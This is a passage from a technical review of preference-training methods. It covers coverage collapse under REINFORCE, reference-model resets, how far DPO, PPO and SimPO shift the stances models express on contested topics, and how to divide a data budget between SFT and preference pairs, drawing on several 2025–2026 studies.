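Once the model has found the preferred answer, ordinary on-policy training may be enough. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of online DPO that discards the old pairs and draws a new batch from the current model in each round. If the first batch is large enough, the updated model ends up in a region around the target where every model has better coverage than the starting one. This makes the next batch more informative, which brings the model closer still. In the table above, for example, a model that has moved from 0.1% to 10% on A produces useful pairs 90 times as often.

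In this setting, an on-policy learner's error shrinks by a constant factor each round, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels in total, where $C$ is the batch size needed for good coverage. An offline learner, which is restricted to the starting model's responses, needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is $4.6C$ labels on-policy and $10{,}000C$ offline. The on-policy learner's first batch must still be large enough for good coverage.

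The assumptions are fairly strong. The model is a linear softmax policy, so a response's log-probability changes only through a weighted sum of fixed features. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the target is a model that training can produce, and each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss. The target's responses must also vary in every feature. Kim and colleagues define coverage by comparing how much the features vary under two policies, so their $C$ isn't interchangeable with the 998 above. In the example behind their lower bound, $C$ grows exponentially with the distance between the starting parameters and the target's.

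They also propose a hybrid sampler that avoids this dependence. Before training, it uses the features to choose comparisons that would leave as little uncertainty as possible about any difference in reward. Two rounds are enough because the sampler doesn't depend on the model writing informative responses by chance. Choosing comparisons this way is straightforward when the features are known and the list of responses is modest, but much harder when the possible responses are all texts of a few hundred words. In their experiments with language models, on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

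### How coverage can collapse during training

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that coverage can also get worse as reward improves under REINFORCE. They measure coverage as the expected number of attempts until the model produces an optimal response (one divided by the probability of producing one), averaged over prompts.

For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt in which the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six, but training raises the expected number of attempts needed to get one to roughly $e^{k/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $k$. The number of training steps grows at least in proportion to this number. Each response has its own logit and the gradients are exact, so neither interference between responses nor sampling noise can cause this increase. Best-of-N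 sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the best, would find an optimal response within a handful of attempts from the same starting model.

A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6, and a nearly-as-good answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2. The remaining third is spread over a huge number of bad answers with a reward of 0. REINFORCE changes each answer's logit at a rate of

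$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the average reward. The nearly-as-good answer is three times as common, so its logit grows faster at first, and it takes probability from the best answer as well as from the bad ones. Solving the equations for very small steps gives a low point of 0.24% for the best answer, at which the average reward has risen from 0.62 to 0.90. If the nearly-as-good answer has a reward of 0.95 instead, the low point is about one in 58 million. The best answer does win eventually, but only after an extremely long wait. This is the vanishing gradient again, except that here training itself created the gap.

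A developer satisfied with a reward of 0.95 would never notice the collapse. It matters when the remaining difference is important, as it might be if the best answer takes the intended position and the runner-up is an evasive compromise that raters mostly tolerate.

In the construction by Huang and colleagues, a KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back strongly only after coverage has already become exponentially bad.

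They argue that online DPO with a fixed reference model is prone to the same failure, because a version of it has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective. This isn't a proof, since two methods with the same optimum can take different paths to it. Kim and colleagues find that coverage improves in a method of this kind, but they assume exact minimisation in every round, and the DPO loss has no misleading plateaus in their linear models. With a weak KL penalty, the target also lies far from the starting model, so the first batch they require can be exponentially large. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues count labels, while the other result concerns the number of gradient steps.

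### Why resetting the reference model helps

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose in 2026 is to replace the reference model with the latest trained model at regular intervals. Each stage then maximises reward minus a strong KL penalty towards the model from the end of the previous stage. If every stage reaches its optimum, the policy after $t$ stages is

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

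where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Every stage multiplies the odds of a better answer over a worse one, regardless of how common either is, so the best answer never loses probability. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and with $\eta$ equal to 1, the best answer catches up after 11 stages. With rewards of 1 and 0.95, it takes 22.

Real training only approximates each stage's optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that if the approximation is close enough, the model keeps producing optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model did on most prompts. The number of stages needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting coverage. For linear softmax policies trained with a simplified version of PPO, the bounds on samples and gradient steps grow in proportion to the starting coverage itself, and with $1/\varepsilon^3$.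 Resets therefore stop training from making a gap worse, but the bounds on samples and gradient steps are still large when the initial gap is large.

The experiment is a single simulation on a modified version of their construction. With a fixed reference model, REINFORCE plateaued for a long time while coverage collapsed. When the reference model was reset every 100 steps, coverage kept improving and training converged much faster. The experiment didn't involve training a language model, but developers already use resets for language models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models. The developers of the ProRL training recipe reported that a penalty towards a fixed reference model could come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

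Resets have a drawback for preference training in particular. The theory assumes that the reward is correct, but RLHF uses a learned reward model, and resets remove the fixed reference model that keeps the language model near text the reward model can score accurately. One way to keep the reward model reliable is to retrain it as the language model changes. DeepSeek's developers did this for an earlier model, DeepSeekMath, and reset the reference model each time they retrained the reward model.

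### Applying the bounds to large models

These bounds are a poor guide to how many labels a developer should buy. The chi-squared bound contains $\log|\Pi|$, which is about 11 billion for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters. With a coverage coefficient of 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the formula gives about eleven trillion pairs, even before its other constants, while real preference training works with a tiny fraction of that.

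The coefficient can also exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose the target differs from the reference model only slightly in style, with a coefficient of 1.05 for each token. If the tokens are independent, the coefficient for a 200-token response is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A language model doesn't need thousands of times as much data to learn a mild change of style, because what it learns from one response carries over to others. Measures based on features, like the one Kim and colleagues use, account for this carry-over, but nobody knows the right features for a large network. For a change of stance, the total probability of all acceptable answers is more informative than the probability of any particular wording.

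The bounds are more useful for predicting how the need for samples and labels changes. They suggest that an answer ten times rarer takes about ten times as many samples to find, that labels on the model's own responses become less useful at the same rate, and that better coverage early in training reduces the samples and labels needed later. None of the experiments above tests this by starting a large language model from several levels of coverage. The closest is the puzzle study by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where the best predictor of success was a count that, for a rare answer, is nearly proportional to its starting probability. But success on some puzzles carried over to others, which a bound that treats every prompt separately would rule out.

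## Can preference training change values the model already expresses?

A developer who wants a model to take a different position on immigration cares about what it tells users, but how the model ranks two fixed responses may show little about that. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues tracked the positions models express through SFT and then preference training. They conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values and that preference training on the usual datasets rarely changes them. They also show that preference pairs with a stronger contrast in values can change them. The figures in their appendix show larger changes than their text suggests.

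### Measuring a model's stance

The questions come from PRISM, a dataset of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. Bhatia and colleagues grouped the prompts by subject, removed the purely factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, climate change and the death penalty. One of the 550 questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then classified each answer's stance, and Bhatia and colleagues averaged the probabilities it gave to support, neutral and oppose. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from a different company, gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

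They measure drift magnitude, which is the change in a stance's share between the start and end of a training stage. They also measure drift time, which is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. If support rises from 20% to a peak of 60% and comes within that interval after a tenth of the updates, the drift magnitude is 0.4 and the drift time is 0.1.

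Drift time means little when a share barely moves, because the highest point of a nearly flat line is mostly noise. In some runs, for example, the magnitude is 0.00 and the drift time is 1.00.

### What supervised fine-tuning does to stances

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They trained each model with SFT for three epochs on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

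SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3B's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. SFT on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The results differ because 72% of the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

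In a sample of 500 neutral answers from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. Much of what looks like a shift to neutrality may therefore be the model learning to refuse.

SFT changed stances early in its run, but this doesn't show that it needs fewer examples than preference training. Nine percent of three passes through WildChat is nearly 70,000 conversations, more than the 60,908 pairs in the larger preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used next.

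### Small changes from standard preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant whose loss has no reference model. They describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent. For each of the three topics they list, the table shows the largest change in any stance's share, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback.

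| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 10 | 27 |

"Minimal" is a fair description of some of these changes, but not all. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, more than the 15 points that SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration. Still, the changes are modest for three epochs of training on 60,000 pairs, and none comes close to reversing a stance.

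There are two plausible reasons. The pairs may have too little contrast, with the chosen and rejected responses expressing nearly the same values. Or the model's existing stance may make training less effective, even when the pairs clearly favour a different one.

Bhatia and colleagues found direct support for the first explanation. They scored the stances of the chosen and rejected responses in both datasets, and most pairs differed very little in stance. The responses differed more in length, tone and style. Training on such pairs can work exactly as intended without changing a model's opinions, because nothing in the data favours one opinion over another.

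### Training on pairs with opposite stances

To separate the two explanations, Bhatia and colleagues made preference pairs whose responses contrasted strongly. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model, write two responses to each, one supporting the relevant value and one opposing it. They then trained on the pairs twice, once with the supportive response marked as chosen and once with the labels reversed.

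The paper's main text discusses immigration, using the Llama 3B model trained on WildChat. PPO hardly changed the model's stance. For DPO, the text gives 0.53 with labels favouring support and 0.46 with labels favouring opposition, and describes these as levels the model reached. The appendix shows that both are changes, with support rising by 53 points in the first case and opposition by 46 in the second. The paper interprets the results as showing that DPO strengthens a stance SFT already favoured but only partly instils one it didn't. A difference of 7 points is weak evidence for that.

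The appendix gives the two smaller models' results on all 11 topics. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the share of the stance that the labels favoured.

| Starting model | Labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SFT on WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama 3B, SFT on WildChat | Opposition | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 4B, SFT on WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
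| Qwen 4B, SFT on WildChat | Opposition | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| SFT on Alpaca (see below) | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| SFT on Alpaca (see below) | Opposition | +36 | +27 | +2 |

For the Alpaca results, the appendix lists exactly the same 198 drift magnitudes for Llama 3B and Qwen 4B, although their drift times differ. One set is probably a copying error, so the magnitudes may be right for only one of the two models.

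DPO changed stances far more with these high-contrast pairs than with UltraFeedback, so low contrast must be a large part of why standard data has little effect. The share of relevant pairs may also matter, because every pair in the new dataset concerns one of the 11 topics, while only some pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF do. A model might change its stances little if it saw a few high-contrast pairs among thousands about cooking and code.

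The evidence that a model's starting stance limits DPO is mixed. Qwen fits Bhatia and colleagues' account, because its supportive share rose about twice as much as its opposing share did under the reversed labels. Llama moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. On the death penalty, both models moved much further towards opposition. Llama moved 81 points towards opposition and 30 towards support, while Qwen moved 50 points towards opposition and 16 towards support.

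Abortion is the clearest case of a large change, where DPO moved the same model almost completely in either direction, depending on the labels. The reported changes imply that after SFT on WildChat, at least 86% of Llama's answers on abortion were neutral and fewer than one in ten opposed it. After DPO with labels favouring opposition, more than nine in ten opposed it. With the labels reversed, about nine in ten supported it.

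That model had started out neutral, so neither change reversed an opinion it was expressing. The Alpaca results do include a reversal, on abortion. Before DPO, roughly half of the answers were supportive and between 17% and 30% were opposed. After DPO with labels favouring opposition, at least 85% were opposed.

Changes in share don't compare the two directions well, though, because a model that already supports something in 80% of its answers can gain at most 20 points of support but could gain 80 or more points of opposition. This ceiling probably explains why the Alpaca models, which already leaned towards support, gained so little support from labels that favoured it.

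The results on racism are hard to interpret. When labels favoured opposition to racism, DPO increased the share of Llama's answers that GPT-4o classed as opposing racism by 15 percentage points, but it also increased the share classed as supporting racism by 18 points. GPT-4o may not have identified support reliably on this topic.

### Does the algorithm explain the differences?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and found that stances moved further with a smaller penalty. But if the Alpaca results are right, the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO with the same coefficient raised opposition by an average of 36 points, more than DPO did.

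Some of this may be due to how varied the starting model's answers were. If nearly all the sampled answers are neutral, as they were on abortion after SFT on WildChat, PPO seldom has a supportive or opposing answer to reinforce. The Alpaca model gave supportive, neutral and opposing answers fairly often, so PPO had more to work with. This is only a guess. Bhatia and colleagues don't report how much the reward varied, and PPO added just 11 points of support on abortion to the same Alpaca model.

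SimPO showed the most lopsided results after SFT on WildChat, raising support by 15 to 17 points on average and opposition by at most one point. Its loss contains no reference model, so a tie to the reference model can't explain the difference. Evidently, the starting model can make it harder to train in one direction than another simply because training begins there.

Bhatia and colleagues found that SimPO moves stances less than DPO, and that changing SimPO's target margin, the lead it aims to give the chosen response over the rejected one, made little difference. They suggest that SimPO moves stances less because it stops increasing this lead once it reaches the margin. If so, a larger margin should have allowed more drift.

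A simpler explanation for DPO's larger effect on values is its learning rate. The DPO runs used $10^{-5}$, 20 times the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ used for PPO and SimPO. These rates follow published recommendations for each method, so the comparison shows what a developer might get by using common settings. It doesn't show that DPO's loss is inherently better at changing values.

### Gradient strength and beta

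DPO starts every preference pair with the same update weight, however likely the chosen response is under the reference model. After that, the weight depends only on how far training has changed the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This contradicts Bhatia and colleagues' claim that the gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen response a fairly high probability, which they use to explain why models trained with DPO only partly adopt an opposed stance.

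The more likely reason is that the same increase in a stance's odds can change how often the model expresses it by different amounts. If the odds rise tenfold, a stance the model expresses 30% of the time rises to 81%, while one it expresses 1% of the time rises only to 9%. A model can therefore learn at the same rate in both directions and still seem harder to train in one of them.

Training may also suppress the rejected stance without teaching the chosen one. When Bhatia and colleagues trained Qwen to oppose action on climate change, the share of its answers supporting action fell by 37 points, but neutral answers rose by 28 points and opposing ones by only 8. This resembles likelihood displacement, but they didn't report the probabilities of the responses themselves, so the cause may not be the same.

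They also reverse the effect of beta in DPO. A larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference model, but they say it lets the model move further away. They describe the effect correctly for PPO, where it is the same.

They report that an experiment on Llama 3B confirmed their description. The measurement could still be right, because a small beta can slow a short run, although common optimisers should cancel most of that effect. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that rankings were easier to correct with a lower beta. The experiment is therefore a puzzling exception, and it doesn't show that raising beta loosens the tie to the reference model.

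### Why 84 pairs were enough for moral choices

*HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that DPO can change a model's values with very little data. Its dataset consists of 12,000 short moral stories translated from English into French and adapted to French culture. Each story gives a norm, a situation and a character's intention, followed by one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it. In one story, the norm is that ignoring a parent's phone calls is hurtful, and the character either answers or ignores his parents' call while he is out with friends.

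Leteno and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral 7B, a base model from 2023, to prefer either the moral or the immoral actions, using 8, 84, 840 or 8,400 pairs. They tested each trained model on 3,500 other stories by checking which action had the lower perplexity, a per-token measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Training on 84 pairs for three epochs, only about 32 updates at their batch size, already shifted the preference noticeably. With 840 pairs, the model preferred the intended kind of action almost every time, in both directions and in both languages, although the preference was slightly easier to shift in English than in French.

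It was so easy mainly because Mistral had almost no initial preference to overcome. Before training, it preferred the moral action in 44% of the English stories and 49% of the French ones. The two English versions had average perplexities of 3.32 and 3.23, a difference of roughly 1.5 in log-probability over a story of about 56 tokens. The difference must vary more than that across individual stories, but probably much less than it does across pairs of long chatbot replies. With a beta of 0.1, a pair whose target version starts 1.5 behind keeps over 90% of its initial update weight until its ranking flips.

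The actions are also short, about 17 tokens in English, and the moral and immoral versions are nearly the same length, so length distorts the log-ratios far less than in ordinary preference data.

The data are also narrow. Every pair contrasts an action that follows a stated norm with one that breaks it, so a single rule gets them all right. The test stories come from the same collection and follow the same format, so an update on one story helps with nearly all the others. A general preference dataset has no such common rule, and what the model learns from a pair about coding may not help with a pair about medical advice.

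The scoring method matters at least as much. DPO trains the relative probability of two given actions, which is almost exactly what the test measures. Bhatia and colleagues instead sampled full answers and judged the position each one expressed. A model can learn to give the immoral action a higher probability than the moral one without ever recommending it in a full answer.

Leteno and colleagues found evidence that the two measures give different results. When they asked Mistral's instruction-tuned version to choose between the actions, with the norm included in the prompt, it picked the moral one in 94% of the English stories and 84% of the French ones. By perplexity, the same model preferred the moral action in only 46% of the English stories and 49% of the French ones. The model therefore expresses strongly moral values when asked, but its probabilities don't favour the moral action.

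The study didn't test which options the DPO-trained models would choose, so it's unknown whether 840 pairs would have changed their answers as well as their rankings. It shows that DPO can quickly create a ranking where the model has no clear preference, but not that DPO can quickly reverse a value the model already expresses.

### Is SFT better at changing values?

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared how well SFT and DPO change values that models already express. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and conformity. They wrote 594 statements expressing these values and had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rate each statement's importance from 1 to 6. All three models rated most of the values fairly high.

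Nie and colleagues then used SFT to lower a model's ratings for one value at a time. They trained the model to rate every statement about the target value 1 and to keep its original ratings for the rest. On statements that weren't in the training data, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Ratings for the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

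Nie and colleagues tested whether the change went beyond questionnaires using 2,838 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone recently out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. They measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards the verdict that fits the weakened value, with partial credit for a neutral verdict. GPT-4o labelled the value at stake in each post, and two human annotators found its labels reasonable in a sample of 290.

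| Model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | +5.1 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | +18.5 | +0.3 |

SFT moved all three models in the intended direction, while DPO had almost no effect on two of them and moved the third in the wrong direction. However, the two methods used different training data. SFT trained the models to give numerical ratings, while DPO trained them to prefer a statement rejecting the value over one endorsing it. Giving a rating is closer to giving a verdict, since both are short judgements.

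Nie and colleagues also chose which DPO version to keep by its reward margin, which measures how much training raised the preferred statement's likelihood relative to the other's. That margin can grow a lot while the model still ranks the other statement higher. The comparison shows that their SFT recipe worked better than their DPO recipe, but a broader conclusion about the two methods would require matched training data.

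SFT didn't always change behaviour either. Training the models to give conformity a low rating lowered their ratings on the questionnaire, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the statements about conformity described restraint, such as following rules. When they rewrote the statements to describe actions, all three models' verdicts moved 2 to 4 points in the right direction. Training models to rate values higher had a weaker effect than training them to rate values lower, probably because most ratings were already high.

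There is some evidence from Gemini, a much larger system, that SFT matters more than the later stages. Bhatia and colleagues cite *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, as evidence that their finding extends from values to safety. If SFT does set most of Gemini's safety behaviour, the pattern also holds beyond small open models trained by academics.

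But a finding about one company's training process may reflect how its developers used SFT rather than what SFT can do. If most examples of safe behaviour appear during SFT, that stage will have the largest effect, even if preference training could have taught the same behaviour. Safety behaviour also differs from opinions about abortion or immigration because a company normally wants every stage to keep its model safe, so it has no reason to use later stages to reverse what the model learned in SFT.

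### Training on one value at a time

The most recent study to train models on individual values suggests that DPO can change the values a model expresses when the preference pairs are well chosen. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using a separate run for each value.

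Before DPO, they gave each model SFT on about 20,000 examples from which they removed anything relevant to the 66 values. This taught the models to follow instructions while limiting how much SFT could shape those values. They then searched six public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one response was clearly closer to a given value. They found enough pairs for 49 of the values, with 4,000 pairs for each and no pair used twice.

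That makes 196,000 pairs with a clear contrast in some value, all from ordinary public data. Bhatia and colleagues found little contrast in most pairs from two of the same sources, but the results are compatible. Their study looked at stances on 11 contested topics, while the newer one looked for much more general values and kept only pairs with a clear difference. Public datasets may contain plenty of information about values, but spread across so many values that training on all the data at once changes none of them much.

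Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions, and had a language model judge which value each response followed. They report that training on a value consistently made models follow it more, both with DPO and in separate SFT runs on synthetic examples.

This is good evidence that preference training can instil a value, but weaker evidence that it can reverse one. The training targeted values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and a model that learned from ordinary text probably leans towards many of these already. The SFT before DPO was also deliberately neutral, so DPO didn't have to undo earlier training in the opposite direction.

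Training on one value also changed how closely models followed others, so a developer who uses DPO to change one value may change several others too. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations when it acted on each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

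## How does supervised fine-tuning help before preference training, and how much is needed?

Developers have put SFT before preference training since the early days of RLHF. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT in those pipelines gives the model general knowledge, and reinforcement learning then improves a particular ability. In the supervised stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, then trains on the rewrites. Bai and colleagues wanted this stage to shift the distribution of the model's responses so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration and less time. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the chosen responses if no suitable SFT model exists, to bring the reference model closer to whatever produced the preference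 pairs.

### What a warm start changes

Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as a form of reinforcement learning, which helps explain why it moves rare answers so much faster. Suppose the model samples answers and gets a reward only when it reproduces the training example, equal to one divided by that answer's current probability. The average update then equals the SFT update. In the two-answer example, the model would sample A once in a thousand tries and get a reward of 1,000, so the large reward makes up for A's rarity. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the same reward for A however rare it is.

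Suppose a warm start raises the probability of A from 0.001 to 0.1, which takes 4.8 units of training time. A group of eight sampled answers then contains at least one A 57% of the time, up from 0.8%.

The rewards also vary more. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the reward standard deviation rises from 0.03 to 0.3, and the expected gradient becomes 90 times larger. Reinforcement learning then takes another 13 units to make A and B equally likely. The two stages together take about 18 units, compared with 1,013 without SFT.

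SFT also changes the reference model, since the reference is normally the SFT model. With a beta of 0.1 and raters who all prefer A, DPO takes 47 units of training time after SFT, compared with 169 from the original model. It would take 61 if it started from the SFT model but kept the original model as the reference, so most of the time saved comes from the better starting point.

The choice of reference model matters far more when raters disagree. If 60% of them prefer A, perfectly trained DPO gives A a probability of 86.5% with the SFT model as the reference, but only 5.5% with the original model. In the second case, DPO would undo part of the warm start by lowering A's probability from the 10% it had after SFT.

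The table gives the same calculations for smaller and larger warm starts. Each training time is the time until A and B are equally likely, and the DPO columns use a beta of 0.1.

| A's probability after SFT | SFT time | Reinforcement-learning time afterwards | DPO time afterwards | Coverage coefficient | A's probability after perfect DPO, 60% of raters for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (no SFT) | 0 | 1,012.8 | 168.6 | 998 | 5.5% |
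| 0.01 | 2.3 | 108.2 | 104.3 | 100 | 36.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 13.3 | 46.5 | 10 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 96.1% |

The first 2.3 units of SFT shorten reinforcement learning by about 900 units, the next 2.5 by about 95, and the next 1.7 by about 10. A small amount of SFT can therefore provide most of the benefit, as it did when Razin and colleagues used only 1% of the labelled inputs. DPO benefits more evenly from each unit of SFT, because its training time depends less steeply on the starting deficit at this beta.

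SFT alone would bring A to 50% in 7.9 units, faster than any combination in the table. But this assumes the developer already has perfect examples of A. Real examples cost money, contain mistakes and cover only some prompts, and a model that imitates them has no direct way to learn which of its own answers are better.

### What SFT leaves out

SFT on chosen responses gives the model no information about the rejected ones. This makes no difference in the two-answer example, but with more answers, SFT can raise the probability of both a good answer and a bad one.

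Suppose the model gives a correct step-by-step solution 0.1% of the time, a flawed solution in the same format 0.9% of the time, and a one-word answer otherwise. If SFT teaches only the format, it might make both solutions ten times as likely, at 1% and 9%. The correct solution is then much easier to sample, but the flawed one is still nine times as likely as the correct one, so the reference log-ratio between them hasn't changed.

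Li, Yu and Wang (2026) raise this problem in *From SFT to RL*, which studies how to find security flaws in code. A program and its repaired version may differ by a single line, and SFT on correct analyses doesn't directly train the model to tell a sound analysis from an unsound one. This is consistent with the low ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues and Liu, Liu and Cohan found in SFT models.

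### How to divide a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget for training data has to divide it between SFT examples and preference pairs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this choice in over 1,000 training runs. Their main experiments used the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none used for SFT and the rest for DPO on preference pairs.

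With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, performance tended to improve as the share of preference data rose, but removing SFT entirely made it worse. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

In these comparisons, an SFT example and a preference pair are assumed to cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to create their mathematics data, an SFT example cost $0.0023 and a preference pair $0.0011. Those prices strengthen the case for spending more on preference data. The price ratio may be quite different for human data, since an expert might take an hour to write a good answer but a minute to compare two.

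None of the four tasks requires a model to give up a strongly held opinion. They mostly teach a skill or style, so the best shares may not apply to changing a model's values. The mathematics task comes closest to reversing a habit, because the base model usually skipped the reasoning that the training data required.

### The cold start on mathematics

Raghavendra and colleagues call the failure of DPO without SFT the cold-start problem. Applying DPO directly to the smaller base models brought little or no improvement on any task. In larger models, it eventually improved summarisation and instruction following, but improved mathematics only modestly.

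To find out how much SFT would solve the problem, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a budget of 10,000 examples and used 1,000, 100 or none of them for SFT. They followed this with either DPO or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a related method that can learn from responses marked good or bad without pairing them. Using even a small share of the examples for SFT helped substantially in mathematics, while instruction following improved more gradually. They report that giving SFT less than a tenth of the budget led to gains of 15% to 20% on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

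They also read 50 of the models' answers to GSM8K problems. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning in a set format. After DPO alone, it reasoned in steps more often but didn't reliably follow the format, and its accuracy barely improved. When 10% of the budget went to SFT, the model learned the format and got many more answers right.

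Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO, by penalising departures from the reference model, helps preserve the base model's habit of answering without reasoning. When they lowered beta to weaken that penalty, mathematics scores rose only slightly, which suggests that the penalty isn't the whole explanation.

Another likely cause is that DPO trains only on the differences between two responses, whereas SFT trains on every word. If the chosen and rejected solutions open with the same words, the probabilities of those words cancel exactly in the DPO loss, so DPO doesn't teach the model to open that way. Similarly, if both solutions in most pairs used the required format, DPO would have done little to teach it, however many pairs there were. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain why 1,000 SFT examples could achieve what 10,000 preference pairs couldn't.

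### DPO with and without SFT

Two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about whether DPO needs supervised fine-tuning first. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label the rejected one.

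| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Feng and Yang found that DPO did almost as well without SFT as with it, though they ran each setting only once and don't treat the differences as statistically significant. They think DPO worked without SFT because its labels contained nearly the same information as the SFT labels.

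Their paper suggests an even closer match. The DPO loss they print has no reference term:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)]\big)$$

When there are only two labels, the probability of the correct one is $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the printed loss with a beta of 1 is the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used a beta of 0.2, which changes how much each example counts, but the loss still rewards making the correct label more probable than the other.

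They may have used the reference term in training and only left it out of the paper. Even then, the experiment would be an easy case for DPO. They added a new output layer for the two labels, and before training it had learned no preference for the wrong label, so DPO had no established ranking to reverse. The result is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can skip SFT.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) covers more typical tasks, such as tutoring and general instructions, using six models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. It concludes that DPO without SFT often fails to beat a large model trained with SFT alone. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one loss, seemed to depend less on the starting model.

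When Feng and Pilanci started from an SFT model, DPO improved it more than ORPO did. After one epoch of SFT on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B had a length-corrected win rate of 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO raised this to 18.9%, and ORPO raised it to 12.9%. On a tutoring dataset, the win rate rose from 10.9% to 40.7% with DPO and 23.9% with ORPO. Both methods were baselines for Feng and Pilanci's own method, and different settings could change which of the two does better.

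### More epochs of SFT

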